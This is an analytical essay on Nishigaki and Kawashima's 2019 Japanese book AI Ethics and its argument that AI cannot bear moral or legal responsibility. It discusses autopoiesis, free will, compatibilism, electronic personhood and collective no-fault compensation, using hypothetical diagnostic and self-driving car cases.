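# "AI倫理: 人工知能は「責任」をとれるのか" (AI Ethics: Can Artificial Intelligence Take Responsibility?), by Toru Nishigaki and Shigeo Kawashima (2019)

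## Who wrote the book, and what does it set out to answer?

AI ethics is the study of how people ought to build and use artificial intelligence. Much of it concerns responsibility, such as who has to answer for an injury caused by a system that nobody is steering. In *AI倫理* ("AI Ethics", 2019), Toru Nishigaki and Shigeo Kawashima consider whether the system itself could be responsible, and they think it cannot. The book's subtitle, 人工知能は「責任」をとれるのか, means "Can artificial intelligence take responsibility?"

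Chuokoron-Shinsha published the book in September 2019 as number 667 in Chuko Shinsho La Clef, a series of pocket-sized paperbacks. Japan's National Diet Library lists it at 253 pages. Kawashima (2020) lists it at 256 in *人工知能・ロボット・サイボーグの倫理的問題に関する理論的かつ実証的研究*, the final report on a research grant, presumably because one count includes unnumbered pages. In the same report, Kawashima explains why the two academics wrote for general readers. He thinks the relation between new technology and ethics needs discussion outside universities, and that explaining it plainly is one way for researchers to give something back.

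### Nishigaki and Kawashima

Nishigaki came to these questions from engineering. Born in Tokyo in 1948, he studied mathematical engineering at the University of Tokyo and worked on computer software at Hitachi. He later became a professor of information studies at the University of Tokyo, where he is now emeritus, and also taught at Tokyo Keizai University. His main contribution to the book is a theory called fundamental informatics (基礎情報学), which his laboratory began building in the early 2000s. In *基礎情報学の射程* (The Range of Fundamental Informatics), he traces part of the motive to his teaching. When he asked graduate students of information studies what information is, or how to measure it, they gave confused answers. He thought this was because research on information had focused so heavily on quick applications that hardly anyone was attending to the basic concepts, and not because the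 students were lazy.

Nishigaki published *AI原論* (roughly, "Principles of AI"), subtitled "God's Rule and Human Freedom", a year before *AI倫理*. According to Katsuya Yamamoto's review, *＜書評＞ 西垣通著『AI 原論 神の支配と人間の自由』*, Nishigaki argues that machines run on rules from outside while living things revise their own, and he traces the hope for a machine that reaches absolute truth to Judaeo-Christian monotheism. He would rather see AI serve as an "intelligence amplifier" for people.

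Kawashima works on media and information ethics. According to the author's note in his *生成AI社会* (Generative AI Society, 2024), he has a first degree from Keio University and a doctorate in interdisciplinary information studies from the University of Tokyo. When *AI倫理* came out, he was an associate professor at Aoyama Gakuin Women's Junior College and near the end of a three-year grant on the ethics of AI, robots and cyborgs.

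That project combined theory with research into what people in Japan said and thought. Kawashima tracked how newspapers used the words "artificial intelligence", "robot" and "cyborg" over the years, and found that robots had long been mentioned more often than AI, until AI overtook them in recent years. Cyborgs appeared mostly in articles about manga, anime and films. He also ran two nationwide surveys by post, because he distrusted the samples from internet polls. On the theoretical side, he thought early on that nobody could settle the ethics without first clarifying the word "autonomy", which different fields used in different ways. He held a series of workshops on it and turned the results into another 2019 book, *AI時代の「自律性」* ("Autonomy" in the Age of AI). *AI倫理* is the part of this work written for general readers.

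How the two men divided the writing is less clear. In *AIと倫理*, a law journal article, Seiichiro Sakurai (2020) names both as authors but discusses "Professor Nishigaki's AI ethics" throughout. Kawashima counts the book among the results of his own grant. They had worked together before, when Kawashima wrote a chapter on information ethics for a 2018 volume on fundamental informatics that Nishigaki edited.

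### Hiroshi Nakagawa's work on the same problem

Hiroshi Nakagawa, an AI researcher at the Japanese research institute RIKEN, did not write the book but was thinking about responsibility at the same time. Kawashima's report lists both of them among the six speakers at a 2019 conference session on where law and ethics meet as AI and robots develop. In *人工知能技術開発の現時点における倫理的問題の諸相*, a set of slides dated 5 March, Nakagawa (2019) starts from the view that developers ought to be responsible for what they make. He then doubts that this is enough, since the people involved may no longer understand what their systems do. He counts among them programmers, whoever supplied the training data, whoever advertised and sold the product, and the consumers who use it. Because so many people are involved, he concludes that it is time for the law to specify who is responsible when an accident happens.

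Nakagawa also thinks Japanese readers have misunderstood the word "accountability". The usual translation, 説明責任, suggests a duty to explain, but he takes the term to mean explaining who will take responsibility. He would also welcome explanations of a system's output that ordinary users could follow, but considers them extremely hard to produce. He therefore relies on trust, supported by a record of similar past cases, licences for experts, and insurance for the accidents that will happen anyway. His hardest example is an autonomous drone that attacks a civilian by mistake. Blame could fall on the developers of the software packages, the builders of the drone's AI system, the ministry that ordered it, the commanders who deployed it, the government above them, or the citizens who elected that government. Nakagawa finds it difficult to choose among these people and groups, and he never considers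 blaming the drone itself.

### The theory behind the book

Nishigaki and Kawashima consider whether AI can take responsibility, and they rule it out based on what kind of thing a machine is. Kawashima calls the distinction between living things and machines the bridgehead for thinking about AI ethics. Both draw this distinction using a pair of terms from biology.

*Autopoiesis* means self-production. The Chilean biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela introduced the idea in the early 1970s to describe what makes something alive. A living cell builds its own membrane and proteins, which in turn keep the cell going so that it can build more of them. An *allopoietic* machine makes something other than itself. A car factory, for example, makes cars, which do not rebuild the factory, and somebody outside the factory decided that it should make them. Nishigaki says that a living thing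 creates itself, while a machine creates something else and is itself created by another. He counts computers as machines in this sense, however clever the program.

He bases his definition of autonomy on this. An autonomous system sets its own operating rules as it runs, by reference to itself, so an outside observer cannot predict exactly what it will do. A heteronomous system follows explicit rules set from outside, so anyone who knows the rules and the input can in principle work out the output. Engineers call a car "autonomous" if it can drive without a person at the wheel, but by Nishigaki's much more demanding definition such a car is heteronomous. Mixing up the two meanings would cause a good deal of confusion about the book's thesis.

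This theory belongs to a wider family called *neocybernetics*, a name that comes from the literary scholar Bruce Clarke and the media theorist Mark Hansen. Norbert Wiener's older cybernetics dealt with feedback. A thermostat, for example, compares the room's temperature with a target and switches the heating on or off, while an engineer describes the system from outside. In the 1970s Heinz von Foerster included the observer in the system being described. A conversation between two friends is an everyday example. Nishigaki points out that the speaker's meaning does not reach the listener intact, because the listener makes sense of the words using their own knowledge and concepts. He calls living things "closed" systems because each lives in a world of its own construction and cannot step outside it. He denies that this amounts to solipsism. On his account, a shared reality emerges from many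 observers observing one another, though nobody can see it independently of their own point of view.

Fundamental informatics, Nishigaki's own contribution to the family, is a theory of meaning. By "meaning" he means value for something alive, not just what a dictionary records. Suppose you read a novel. The images and feelings that form in you are what Nishigaki calls life information, and they differ from reader to reader. When you put some of this into words, the words are social information. If you email them to a friend, the software and the network handle them as strings of symbols, by rules that don't depend on their meaning, and at that stage they are mechanical information. Nishigaki says the meaning lies dormant until your friend reads the email. It plays no part in the processing, and computers do only this kind of processing.

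The theory covers organisations as well as individuals. In Nishigaki's example of a company meeting, the employees can think whatever they like, so each mind is autonomous. But the meeting takes up only remarks relevant to its topic, and someone who keeps wandering off it is eventually excluded. The employees therefore look like rule-following parts at the level of the company, even though they are free from their own point of view. So whether a person looks autonomous depends on where the observer stands. Nishigaki does not apply this reasoning to computers, which are heteronomous from the start because of where their rules come from. A sceptic might reasonably ask why the viewpoint matters for people but not for computers.

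These ideas are far from widely accepted. Maturana and Varela themselves disagreed about whether autopoiesis applies to societies or only to biological systems such as cells, and Nishigaki devised a separate term for his own layered systems partly to avoid that dispute. Kawashima says that very few people in Japan or elsewhere had used neocybernetics as a foundation for AI ethics. This is evidence of originality, as he suggests, but it also means that few others had tested the foundation.

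### The boom and the singularity

The book came out at the height of what people in Japan called the third AI boom. In *人工知能の倫理* (2017), a paper for a government council on AI, Minao Kukita, who also spoke at the 2019 session, writes that the first two booms, in the 1950s and the 1980s, ended in "winters" when results fell short of expectations. Kukita thought the third was different because deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks on large amounts of data, had produced systems that people were already using in transport, medicine, policing, the military and many other fields.

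Isamu Yamamoto (2019), in *序章 本書の問題意識と概要*, the opening chapter of a book on the economics of AI, searched the morning edition of the *Nikkei*, Japan's main business daily, for "artificial intelligence" and found 107 articles for 2014, 1,096 for 2016 and 2,199 for 2018. A Google Scholar search for Japanese work on AI's economic effects returned 337 items for 2014 and 727 for 2018, so this research roughly doubled while press coverage grew twentyfold. Yamamoto suggests that research lagged partly because the technology had not yet spread very far in practice, which left economists little to measure. Kukita's account makes AI seem more widespread, but both can be true, since a technology can turn up in every sector without being common in any of them. On 29 March 2019, as Sakurai notes, the Japanese government adopted seven principles for a "human-centric" AI society.

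The AI boom brought talk of a singularity, the point at which machines far surpass human intelligence. Kawashima says that *AI倫理* criticizes this idea and works out from there where ethics should go. Starting with the critique matters because it affects how we understand the question of responsibility. Whether a machine can take responsibility sounds like a practical question about the near future if one with a mind greater than ours is on its way. But if that prediction rests on a mistake about what machines are, the urgent problems concern the people who own and use them.

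Nishigaki had already argued against the singularity in *AI原論*. According to Katsuya Yamamoto, one of Nishigaki's examples is the Google experiment in which a neural network learned to pick out pictures of cats. Some took this to mean that AI had begun to learn human concepts by itself. Nishigaki replies that the network had sorted images by appearance and the sorting happened to match ours. Human concepts do not always follow appearance. For example, a Japanese supermarket sells the same fish as *hamachi* if it was farmed and as *buri* if it was caught in the open sea.

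His other argument is against Ray Kurzweil, the best-known proponent of the singularity, who expects superhuman intelligence to come from reverse-engineering the brain. In Yamamoto's summary, Nishigaki objects that human brains are imperfect and asks how copying one could lead to knowledge beyond human reach. This objection seems to me too narrowly aimed at Kurzweil.

A machine does not need absolute truth to outdo people at most tasks, and copying a brain is only one way to try to build such a machine. The objection therefore weakens the case for Kurzweil's route more than the case for very capable machines in general. Nishigaki also warns that people might come to treat AI output as an oracle, and that whoever controls the system could then rule through it while appearing to have decided nothing. This worry holds even if he is wrong about what machines can do.

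### The cases the book takes up

Kawashima says the book covers self-driving cars, a society that watches and sorts people, and AI in creative work. The cars raise the question of responsibility most directly, and the publisher's summary opens with the question of who is responsible when one crashes. In 2017, two years before the book came out, Kawashima and two colleagues presented a conference paper on public attitudes to the "trolley problem" for self-driving cars, in which a vehicle that cannot avoid a collision must hit one party or another.

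Sorting people is a less visible danger, because there may be no crash to investigate. A program scores someone as a poor credit risk or a likely reoffender, and the person may never find out why. Yamamoto reports that Nishigaki feared in *AI原論* that AI could become a cover for racial discrimination. In his 2018 chapter, Kawashima argued that because a society's norms bind its members, a society that runs on AI must take care not to create or worsen discrimination.

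The publisher's summary includes the question of how people should judge the things that AI creates. A bad song doesn't injure anyone, but the question is at least partly about credit, which raises much the same difficulty as blame. Kawashima pursued it in another short book from 2019, *AI×クリエイティビティ* (AI × Creativity), written with Yutaka Kubota. He says they argue there that thinking about creative expression has to start from what is unique in each human being and what remains unknowable in them.

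## Why does the book say that AI cannot bear responsibility?

The core of the argument is a short passage on page 57 of *AI倫理*, which Sakurai quotes. Nishigaki and Kawashima start from whether anyone can predict what an entity will do, and get from there to whether anyone can hold it responsible:

1. An entity can have free will only if nobody can fully predict what it will do. (Other people may still be able to make a good guess.)
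2. If its acts are unpredictable in this way, we can grant it theoretical autonomy, and then free will.
3. Only then is there a moral subject, meaning someone whom others can hold responsible.
4. Because it is a moral subject, it also has practical autonomy.

You may be fairly sure that a friend will order coffee, but she can still ask for tea, so her predictable habits don't count against her free will.

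The passage concerns entities in general. Sakurai applies it to AI by adding that, according to Nishigaki, people can predict the acts of a programmed system. Such a system can't have free will, so it can't be a moral subject either.

In *人工知能の罪* (The Guilt of Artificial Intelligence), Hideaki Sato summarizes the book's distinction between theoretical and practical autonomy (pp. 58–67). Even simple organisms have theoretical autonomy because they set their own rules. Not even the organism knows which rules will emerge. Only those who can make moral judgements and answer for them in society have practical autonomy. A bacterium, for example, has theoretical autonomy, but people do not blame it for an infection.

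To explain why responsibility depends on free will, Sakurai relies on the legal scholar Takehiro Ohya, who describes the law as linking will, act and responsibility. A person who injures someone on purpose or through carelessness has made a choice and must answer for it, but the law has traditionally excused injuries that nobody could have prevented. Sakurai concludes that victims can pursue whoever made or used an AI system, but not the system itself, because it has no will. *Freedom of Will as a Prerequisite for Criminal Liability* (Fenyk, 2026) also explains why the criminal liability of humans has traditionally required a will, and then compares humans with AI systems from the standpoint of Czech law.

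### Living things and their purposes

Unpredictability can't be enough for free will. Nobody knows exactly what the weather will be like two months from now, but a storm doesn't have free will. The passage on page 57 is consistent with this, since it treats unpredictability as necessary but not sufficient. Something else must distinguish a person from a storm, and the authors identify it in other work as life.

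Kawashima (2016), in *Foundations of the ethical issues regarding artificial intelligence*, argues that the AI of the third boom is allopoietic, so its outputs have to serve purposes people have set. He concludes that these systems don't meet the requirements for responsibility, and that the ethics of AI is therefore the ethics of the people around it. This version of the argument doesn't depend on whether a system is predictable, because an unpredictable system could still serve goals set by people.

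Nishigaki combines the two ideas in a short English essay, *The Future of Kokoro in the AI Era* (*kokoro* is Japanese for something like heart and mind together). He asks who should take responsibility when AI makes a wrong diagnosis, and answers with his distinction between autonomous organisms, which nobody can fully predict, and heteronomous machines. He admits that some programs are complex and opaque enough to be "pseudo-autonomous", but he doesn't think this is a reason to treat them as free or accountable.

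Kawashima's later book, *未来技術の倫理* (The Ethics of Future Technology), shows how much weight he and Nishigaki put on life. In it, a table compares humans with machines. Both can reason logically, keep themselves in a steady state, copy themselves and learn, and both have neurons or a working imitation of them. Kawashima gives everyday examples for machines: an air conditioner keeps a room at a steady temperature, a computer copies itself when it makes a backup, and a spam filter learns. He says both have autonomy, but in different senses. Autopoiesis is the only row that separates them, since nobody has yet built a machine that produces itself.

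Kawashima prefers to draw the line by what kind of thing something is, because he finds the results of judging only by what it does absurd. He recalls that the cyberneticist William Ross Ashby built a device of four boxes that returned to equilibrium when disturbed, and described it as alive. John McCarthy, who coined the term "artificial intelligence", wrote that even a thermostat could have beliefs. Kawashima argues that if only what a thing does matters, a refrigerator is alive and thinking.

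But somebody could set a much higher standard than Ashby's and still define it by what a thing can do. A bacterium passes the book's test of life but can't bear responsibility, presumably because it can't understand a rule, foresee harm or weigh one reason against another. It isn't obvious that only living things could have these abilities, so the book needs a further argument that a machine with all of them would still be missing something.

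Kawashima's point about purposes is probably the best reason the book offers. A radiologist also works towards goals that a hospital has set, but she can object to them or resign, and she has a life of her own to weigh against the job. A machine that only serves other people's goals has nothing comparable, however well it reasons about them. Nishigaki and Kawashima aren't alone in looking to biology. In *Could Machines Develop Autonomous Agency?*, Soto and Sonnenschein describe how biologists dropped the idea of agency in the 20th century, when many hoped to reduce life to physics and chemistry, and how the idea has recently returned.

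### A diagnosis that nobody foresaw

Nishigaki's medical example becomes harder to resolve if the system learns. An article from the Japanese Psychological Association (2022) explains that developers in the 1980s interviewed specialists and wrote their know-how into programs as rules, whereas deep learning has since let systems work out their own criteria from data and judge by probability. These systems will therefore make some mistakes even if the developers did nothing wrong.

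Suppose a hospital uses such a system to look for lung cancer, and the system keeps adjusting itself as new results come in. In tests it misses four cancers in every hundred. The hospital then buys a new scanner. By chance, nearly all the first patients scanned on it are healthy, and the system comes to treat the slight grain in the new scanner's images as a sign of health. It clears a patient, Ms Mori, who has a tumour. The developers don't work out why until months later.

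The developers knew roughly how often the system would make mistakes, but they did not know it would make this one. The book says on page 57, however, that a good guess is compatible with free will and that only complete prediction rules it out. If we go by what people could actually predict, the system seems to pass this test for free will, which programmed machines were supposed to fail.

Nishigaki and Kawashima partly concede this. On page 124, in a passage Sakurai also quotes, they write that designers should make AI follow social norms. They expect this to work because AI does as instructed and doesn't form moral views of its own. But they make an exception for AI programs that learn and revise themselves, because even the designers can't easily predict in detail what these programs will do or check that they always follow the norms.

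This isn't quite a contradiction, because "not easily" is weaker than "never". According to Sato, the book holds that AI is predictable in principle even if the details are unknown. In Ms Mori's case, the developers could take a copy of the system from before the scanner arrived, feed it the same images in the same order, and watch it make the same mistake. Nobody could do that with a radiologist. Katsuya Yamamoto finds a fuller version of this reply in Nishigaki's *AI原論*. Living things change both their rules and the rules by which they change them, and nobody outside can observe how. With AI, it may be very difficult to follow these changes, but it's possible in principle.

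The reply keeps the book's argument consistent, but it makes prediction much less important to that argument. If the developers had used physical noise, such as radioactive decay, to generate random numbers for the learning process and kept no record of them, nobody could have predicted the mistake even in principle. Yet adding noise surely wouldn't make the system any more responsible for what happened to Ms Mori. Nishigaki and Kawashima could agree, since they treat unpredictability only as a necessary condition for responsibility. But they would then have to rule the system out on other grounds, and the only ones left are that it isn't alive and has no purposes of its own.

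A similar problem arises for humans, because the radiologist's brain is also a physical system, and someone with complete information about it might be able to predict what she will do. Yamamoto says that Nishigaki associates this sort of determinism with naive realism, the view that the world exists objectively and we simply find ourselves in it. Nishigaki rejects that view and holds that nobody can occupy the standpoint from which a living thing's behaviour would be fully predictable. Readers who accept neocybernetics may find this convincing, but others will see the radiologist and the AI as two complicated physical systems, and may well find the radiologist easier to predict, especially if she has been reading scans in the same way for twenty years.

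So the book's denial that AI can bear responsibility rests almost wholly on its claim about living things, which makes its test an unusual one. In *AI and Responsibility*, Kiener describes two conditions that philosophers commonly apply: control over what happens and knowledge of it. Under those conditions, a system's unpredictability makes it harder to blame the people who built it, but doesn't help qualify the system as a moral subject.

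### Does responsibility need free will?

Many philosophers would object to an earlier step in the argument, which ties responsibility to free will. *Compatibilists* think that people can be responsible even if earlier causes settle everything they do. If they are right, the fact that a system follows its program doesn't rule out holding it responsible.

In his doctoral thesis at Chuo University, *AIの刑事責任* (The Criminal Responsibility of AI), Koki Nezu (2021) uses this idea against people who deny that AI could be responsible. Some say that AI can't reflect morally, others that it can't respond to norms. Nezu thinks these are roundabout ways of saying that it has no free will. He suspects that these people avoid saying so directly because others often reply that brain science may show that humans have no free will either. So he spells out their argument that AI can't be responsible because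 it is a collection of programs and its decisions are therefore determined. Then he attacks the assumption that determinism rules out responsibility.

Nezu's main example comes from work by the philosophers Harry Frankfurt, John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza. A threatens B with something terrible unless B kills C. B was already planning to kill C, and does so for his own reasons. If B had wavered, the threat would have made him do it, so he couldn't have avoided the killing. But the threat didn't affect his decision, and most of us would still hold him responsible. Nezu concludes that responsibility depends on whether the act was the agent's own, not on whether the agent could have done otherwise. He also cites P. F. Strawson, who thought that people would go on reacting emotionally to one another, and holding one another responsible, even if determinism were true.

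Nezu only wants to show that AI responsibility isn't impossible, so that lawyers can use it as a theoretical fiction to protect makers and users from excessive punishment. He doesn't conclude that courts should punish AI. Reprogramming, the seemingly obvious penalty, would also "punish" copies of the system that never harmed anybody if the developers sent the same correction to every hospital.

Nishigaki had already discussed compatibilism in *AI原論*, but his answer doesn't apply to this version of it. As Yamamoto reports it, Nishigaki takes compatibilists to say that people are responsible when they could have chosen something else. On this principle, AI isn't responsible, because it follows algorithms and so has no real options. The case of B and C directly challenges that principle, since B had no real options either. Nishigaki also warns that compatibilism would blur the idea of responsibility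 as AI spreads. An investor who lost money, for example, might say that an AI adviser told them to do it. This is a reasonable worry about the effects of accepting compatibilism, but it doesn't show that compatibilism is false.

The authors have a better reply in Kawashima's 2016 paper. They can give up the idea that B must have been able to do otherwise, and ask what made the killing *his*. Presumably it was his because he wanted C dead and acted on his own plan. The diagnostic system didn't want anything from Ms Mori. The hospital wanted to find cancers, and the developers turned that aim into a score for the software to improve. Even if Nezu is right about determinism, the mistake wasn't the system's own in the way that the killing was B's.

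Compatibilists would reply that B didn't choose his genes or his childhood, and that his hatred of C may have come from what other people did to him. If purposes from outside can become a person's own, perhaps they can become a machine's own too. Nishigaki and Kawashima would answer that an organism makes its own rules as it lives, and a machine doesn't. So compatibilism doesn't refute them, but it changes the question from whether the system could have done otherwise to what makes a purpose one's own. To settle that question, they again need their claim about living things.

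Sato's objection is more fundamental. He thinks the book has free will and responsibility in the wrong order. On his account, when something terrible happens, people first look for someone to blame and only then describe that person as having acted from free will. In an example he takes from the philosopher Yoshimichi Nakajima, a licensed driver hits a group of schoolchildren, though he wasn't speeding, drunk or looking at his phone. Under the law, he is still in "breach of the duty of care", a phrase that expresses what society demands of drivers, although it sounds like a description of his state of mind. If people construct free will when they assign blame, they could construct something like it for AI. Sato thinks whether they should depends on whether society could accept the new convention as reasonable.

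Societies have extended the convention to animals before, and Sato describes how courts in medieval Europe tried them under the same procedures as human defendants. Citing Ohya, he explains that this now seems pointless because people can foresee punishment and change their behaviour, but a boar can't understand the law. This explanation is awkward for Nishigaki and Kawashima because being alive plays no part in it. A boar is alive, but it fails Ohya's test because it doesn't understand rules. Current AI systems can at least read a rule and adjust what they do to fit it, though that is far from showing that they deserve blame.

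### Novels, bodies and the appearance of a person

Sakurai quotes Nishigaki, without giving a page, as saying that computers don't interpret the meaning of the world through a body, as living things do. Nishigaki therefore thought they could manage little more than formulaic replies, and that machine translation could handle simple everyday sentences but not a novel.

He connects this limit to the *symbol grounding problem*, the question of how symbols become connected to things in the world. If you read that a character burned her tongue on hot soup, you know what "hot" means partly because you have burned your own. A computer has only the word and its relations to other words. Sakurai accepts that the language software of the time didn't handle meaning, but he is less pessimistic about its future. Researchers were already representing words as lists of numbers, based on how people used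 them. He thinks deep learning might use such lists to get closer to human meaning, which would make replies more human.

Sakurai was right about performance. In March 2023, Masako Ota, a researcher at Toyo University, told an audience that ChatGPT could converse like a person and write poems and novels. The language models of 2025 and 2026 can do much more, including translating whole novels, and professional translators use them on difficult books. In June 2026, Hiroo Yamagata released a Japanese translation of Stanisław Lem's *Dialogues*, a long philosophical work, and listed the AI model Grok beside himself as translator. It is debatable whether AI matches the best literary translators, but "formulaic replies" is no longer a fair description of its output.

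The argument about responsibility on page 57 doesn't depend on how well a machine translates, since a perfect translator could still be an allopoietic machine with no purposes of its own. But the failed prediction weakens the book in another way. Nishigaki had treated bad translation as a visible consequence of having no body. Now that the translations are no longer bad, either machines can translate a novel without bodily meaning, or they have found another route to it. Either way, he can no longer point to clumsy language as evidence that the machine lacks something. Nezu (2022), in *AI責任肯定論の動向* (Trends in Arguments for AI Responsibility), describes a similar shift among lawyers. Around 2014, those who wrote about AI responsibility were mostly running thought experiments, and assumed that AI could not really bear it. He thinks deep learning has made it hard to start from that assumption.

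As AI gets better at language, it also becomes easier to mistake for a person. Sakurai uses the term *pseudo-personality* (疑似人格) for AI's false appearance of being a person. He recalls that in the 1960s many people couldn't believe that ELIZA, a simple conversation program, was only a program, and he expected smart speakers to have a stronger effect. Kawashima had warned in 2016 that people grow fond of things modelled on living creatures. He thought that if enough people became too attached to AI, society would have to respond, while remembering that AI is still a machine.

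Suppose the hospital's system writes to Ms Mori to say it is sorry. Drawing on research into apologies, Sato says that the core of an apology is accepting responsibility and expressing remorse, and that victims are more willing to forgive if they sense the remorse is real. He leaves open whether anyone could find remorse in a chatbot's words. Nishigaki and Kawashima would say there is none. If the message still moves Ms Mori, she may be less inclined to ask what the hospital and the developers should have done differently.

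## Who answers for the harm if the machine cannot?

If an AI system can't be responsible for what it does, the responsibility has to fall on people or organisations. This is easy to accept when one of them was careless, but harder when they all did their jobs properly and somebody got hurt anyway.

Suppose Mr Hayashi owns a self-driving car. The carmaker bought the vision software, which recognises people and objects, from a supplier. The supplier releases an update that is better at spotting cyclists in heavy rain but takes slightly longer to process each image. Both companies test the update thoroughly, and Mr Hayashi installs it the day it arrives. But the car's braking program ignores images that arrive late, because in the past these were nearly always errors. The delay matters only in heavy rain, after dark, on a road full of reflections, and none of the tests included that combination.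 The car hits a cyclist, Ms Endo, in these conditions and breaks her leg.

This is an *accountability gap*, because Ms Endo has been seriously injured and it seems unfair to blame anyone. Koichi Hori, an AI researcher at the University of Tokyo, warned that such cases would arise even if every developer followed good guidelines, because AI systems that are sound on their own can cause trouble when they interact. Kazuya Matsuura, a philosopher who led a Japanese research project on responsibility and autonomous machines, makes a similar point about people and machines acting together. It is hard to tell whether the occupant or the maker caused an accident and, if it was the maker, whether a designer, a programmer or someone else was at fault.

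The supplier, the carmaker and Mr Hayashi all knew that self-driving cars would sometimes hit people. That may be a good reason to make them pay, but it is a weaker reason to blame them and conclude that there is no gap in responsibility. People who sell or drive ordinary cars know the same thing, and we don't usually blame a careful driver just for choosing to drive.

Self-driving cars are one of the cases in *AI倫理*. In an academic paper from the same year, Kawashima proposed a way to deal with accidents for which no one can be blamed. He wrote the paper partly to argue against a European proposal.

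### The electronic person

In February 2017, the European Parliament passed a resolution asking the European Commission for new civil-law rules on robots. It listed several options, including compulsory insurance and a compensation fund. The most controversial was to eventually give the most sophisticated autonomous robots a special legal status as "electronic persons", responsible for making good any damage they caused. If Mr Hayashi's car had this status, it might hold money that he and the companies had paid in, and Ms Endo would claim against the car.

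More than 150 experts in robotics, AI, law and ethics opposed the idea in an open letter to the Commission in April 2018. They thought it overrated what even the most advanced robots could do. They also argued that none of the existing legal models fitted. If the law treated a robot like a human being, the robot would acquire human rights, such as a right to dignity or pay. If the law treated it like a company or a trust, people would still have to run it. The Commission never proposed the status. In October 2020 Parliament itself said in a resolution on liability for AI that AI systems did not need legal personality.

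Kawashima (2019), in *Collective responsibility under AI network*, objects that an electronic person would be a person in law without being an autopoietic system, so it would lack the basic autonomy of a living thing. He thinks this mismatch would cause ethical problems. The most obvious is that people could shift blame onto the machine. The carmaker could tell Ms Endo that her dispute is with the car, and then have less reason to find out why the brakes failed. In October 2026, Pope Leo XIV similarly warned AI scientists that legal personhood for AI risked obscuring human responsibility.

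The evidence on shifting blame is mixed. In a 2017 discussion in *Human-Information Technology Ecosystem*, a magazine from the Japanese public research institute RISTEX, the engineer Takako Yoshida said that people who wear a robot that assists their movements may, after a while, feel that they alone control their bodies. If something goes wrong, they can still say that the machine took over, and an observer can't easily tell whether they are lying.

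Other people may not accept "the AI did it" as a defence. Satoshi Taguchi ran an experiment in which participants acted as jurors and judged auditors who had failed to spot fraud. They tended to hold the auditors more responsible if they had used AI, especially when the fraud involved an accounting estimate. But these auditors used AI as a tool. The experiment didn't test how jurors would judge them if the AI were an electronic person who could be blamed instead.

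### Kawashima's layers

Kawashima thinks that electronic persons are also unnecessary, because collective responsibility could do the same job. He divides responsibility into three layers:

- **Individual:** a person who clearly did something wrong answers for it.
- **Organisational:** an organisation answers if the failing was clearly its own.
- **Collective:** a wider group, or society, answers if nobody can trace the harm to a particular person or organisation.

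Mr Hayashi would be responsible if he had ignored a warning that a camera was dirty. The carmaker would be responsible if its managers had cut the wet-weather tests to meet a deadline, even if each engineer had done good work. Neither happened in the story, so Ms Endo's injury belongs in the collective layer.

Kawashima gives two reasons for this layer. The victim needs compensation, and without it people may turn against developing or using AI. In 2019 he thought collective responsibility for networks of AI systems was still lacking.

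It could take the form of *no-fault compensation*, in which a victim receives money without having to prove that anyone was careless. Japan has had something like this for medicines since 1980, with a public fund that pays people who suffer serious side effects from drugs they used properly. All drug companies contribute according to their sales, and a company pays extra if its products led to payouts. The fund doesn't pay if somebody else is clearly liable. A similar fund for self-driving cars would pay Ms Endo's hospital bills and leave her free to sue if evidence of carelessness turned up.

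Matsuura's project defines responsibility as *someone* owing *something* to *someone else* in return for *something bad*. The one who owes must be able to deliver, so a doctor can't owe a dead patient their life back. This definition helps explain how a fund can take responsibility when nobody has done wrong, which may seem odd. A carmaker, a supplier and an insurance pool can together pay Ms Endo, explain the accident to her and repair the braking program. They can't give her a culprit who feels remorse, so collective responsibility will disappoint her if that is what she wants. This requirement to deliver is also a problem for electronic persons, because a car owns nothing until people give it money.

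The collective is a better candidate for responsibility than the car, mainly because it contains people who can pay, explain and change things. On Kawashima's theory, society also has a kind of autonomy that a car doesn't. In *The Ethics of Future Technology*, he argues that societies are autopoietic too, since they consist of communications that lead to further communications. A convenience store can replace its cashier, for example, and customers will go on paying as before. But Kawashima also counts a deflationary spiral, in which falling prices and falling profits reinforce each other, as a social system, and a deflationary spiral can't pay Ms Endo's hospital bill. Being autopoietic therefore can't be enough to make a collective responsible.

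### What people in Japan think

Kawashima concluded from his two postal surveys that public opinion, like his theory, favoured a combination of individual, organisational and collective responsibility. An outside organisation drew the respondents from a sample of individuals it maintained.

This is encouraging for him, but it is hard to judge how strong the evidence is, because his grant report gives no percentages or question wordings and leaves the full analysis for an academic book. Many people might support collective compensation in general but change their minds when they hear that drivers or taxpayers would fund it.

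Matsuura's group held a mock trial for members of the public, using a video of an imagined self-driving accident, and surveyed the audience. Respondents mostly assigned responsibility to the maker or the occupants and seldom thought of assigning it to the machine. This fits Kawashima's individual and organisational layers, and suggests that electronic persons would have seemed strange to many people.

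But the public may resist the idea that nobody was at fault. A team led by the legal scholar Tatsuhiko Inatani worked with British researchers to compare how people in Japan and Britain assign blame for self-driving accidents. British respondents traced the accidents to a few fairly clear causes, while Japanese respondents also included less obvious ones and expressed more blame overall. Inatani's team worried that hindsight would lead people in Japan to blame someone too harshly. Once everybody knows about the delayed images, people can easily think the carmaker should have known about them too.

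### Could a machine be responsible as a company is?

Inatani also took part in "Legal Beings", the main Japanese project to take legal personality for AI seriously. Minoru Asada, a roboticist at Osaka University, led it from October 2017 to March 2021.

In the RISTEX discussion, Inatani questions a premise that *AI倫理* relies on, that people with free will control the objects around them. Modern criminal law makes the same assumption and punishes whoever could have controlled the danger. He argues that nobody can fully control a system that keeps learning, and that brain science casts doubt on free will. He would rather start from the kind of society people want to share with these machines and distribute legal responsibility to suit it.

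In his later project, Inatani explains why threatening people with punishment can backfire. A machine may influence users without their noticing, so they can't be expected to resist, and designers can't realistically be expected to predict all such effects. If the law punishes users and designers anyway, people may stop using or developing the technology for fear of penalties they can't foresee. Kawashima shares this concern but keeps the traditional idea of a responsible person.

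Sato describes the Japanese debate about punishing the machine itself. Some argue that deleting a car's program after a fatal crash would satisfy society's desire for retribution. Others reply that a penalty makes no sense for something that doesn't experience it as a burden. Deletion could still prevent another crash, but if it carries no blame, it is a safety measure, much like recalling a car with bad brakes.

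The official evaluators of "Legal Beings" reported in April 2021 that the project found it premature to argue for giving AI legal personality. It also found that existing law would be poorly suited to machines that behave statistically, because it could discourage innovation and might not keep people safe. In practice this is close to Kawashima's position. But calling legal personality premature leaves open the possibility of granting it later, which he rules out for any machine that isn't autopoietic.

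Companies provide the best argument for keeping open the question of whether AI could be a legal subject. A company has no body, but it can own property, make contracts and pay damages. Masao Yanaga, a legal scholar at Meiji University, used this comparison in a project on the legal status of autonomous AI. He asked what would go wrong if the law refused to recognise AI as a legal subject, and whether other legal arrangements could solve the problem. Insurance and a compensation fund could probably solve it for self-driving cars.

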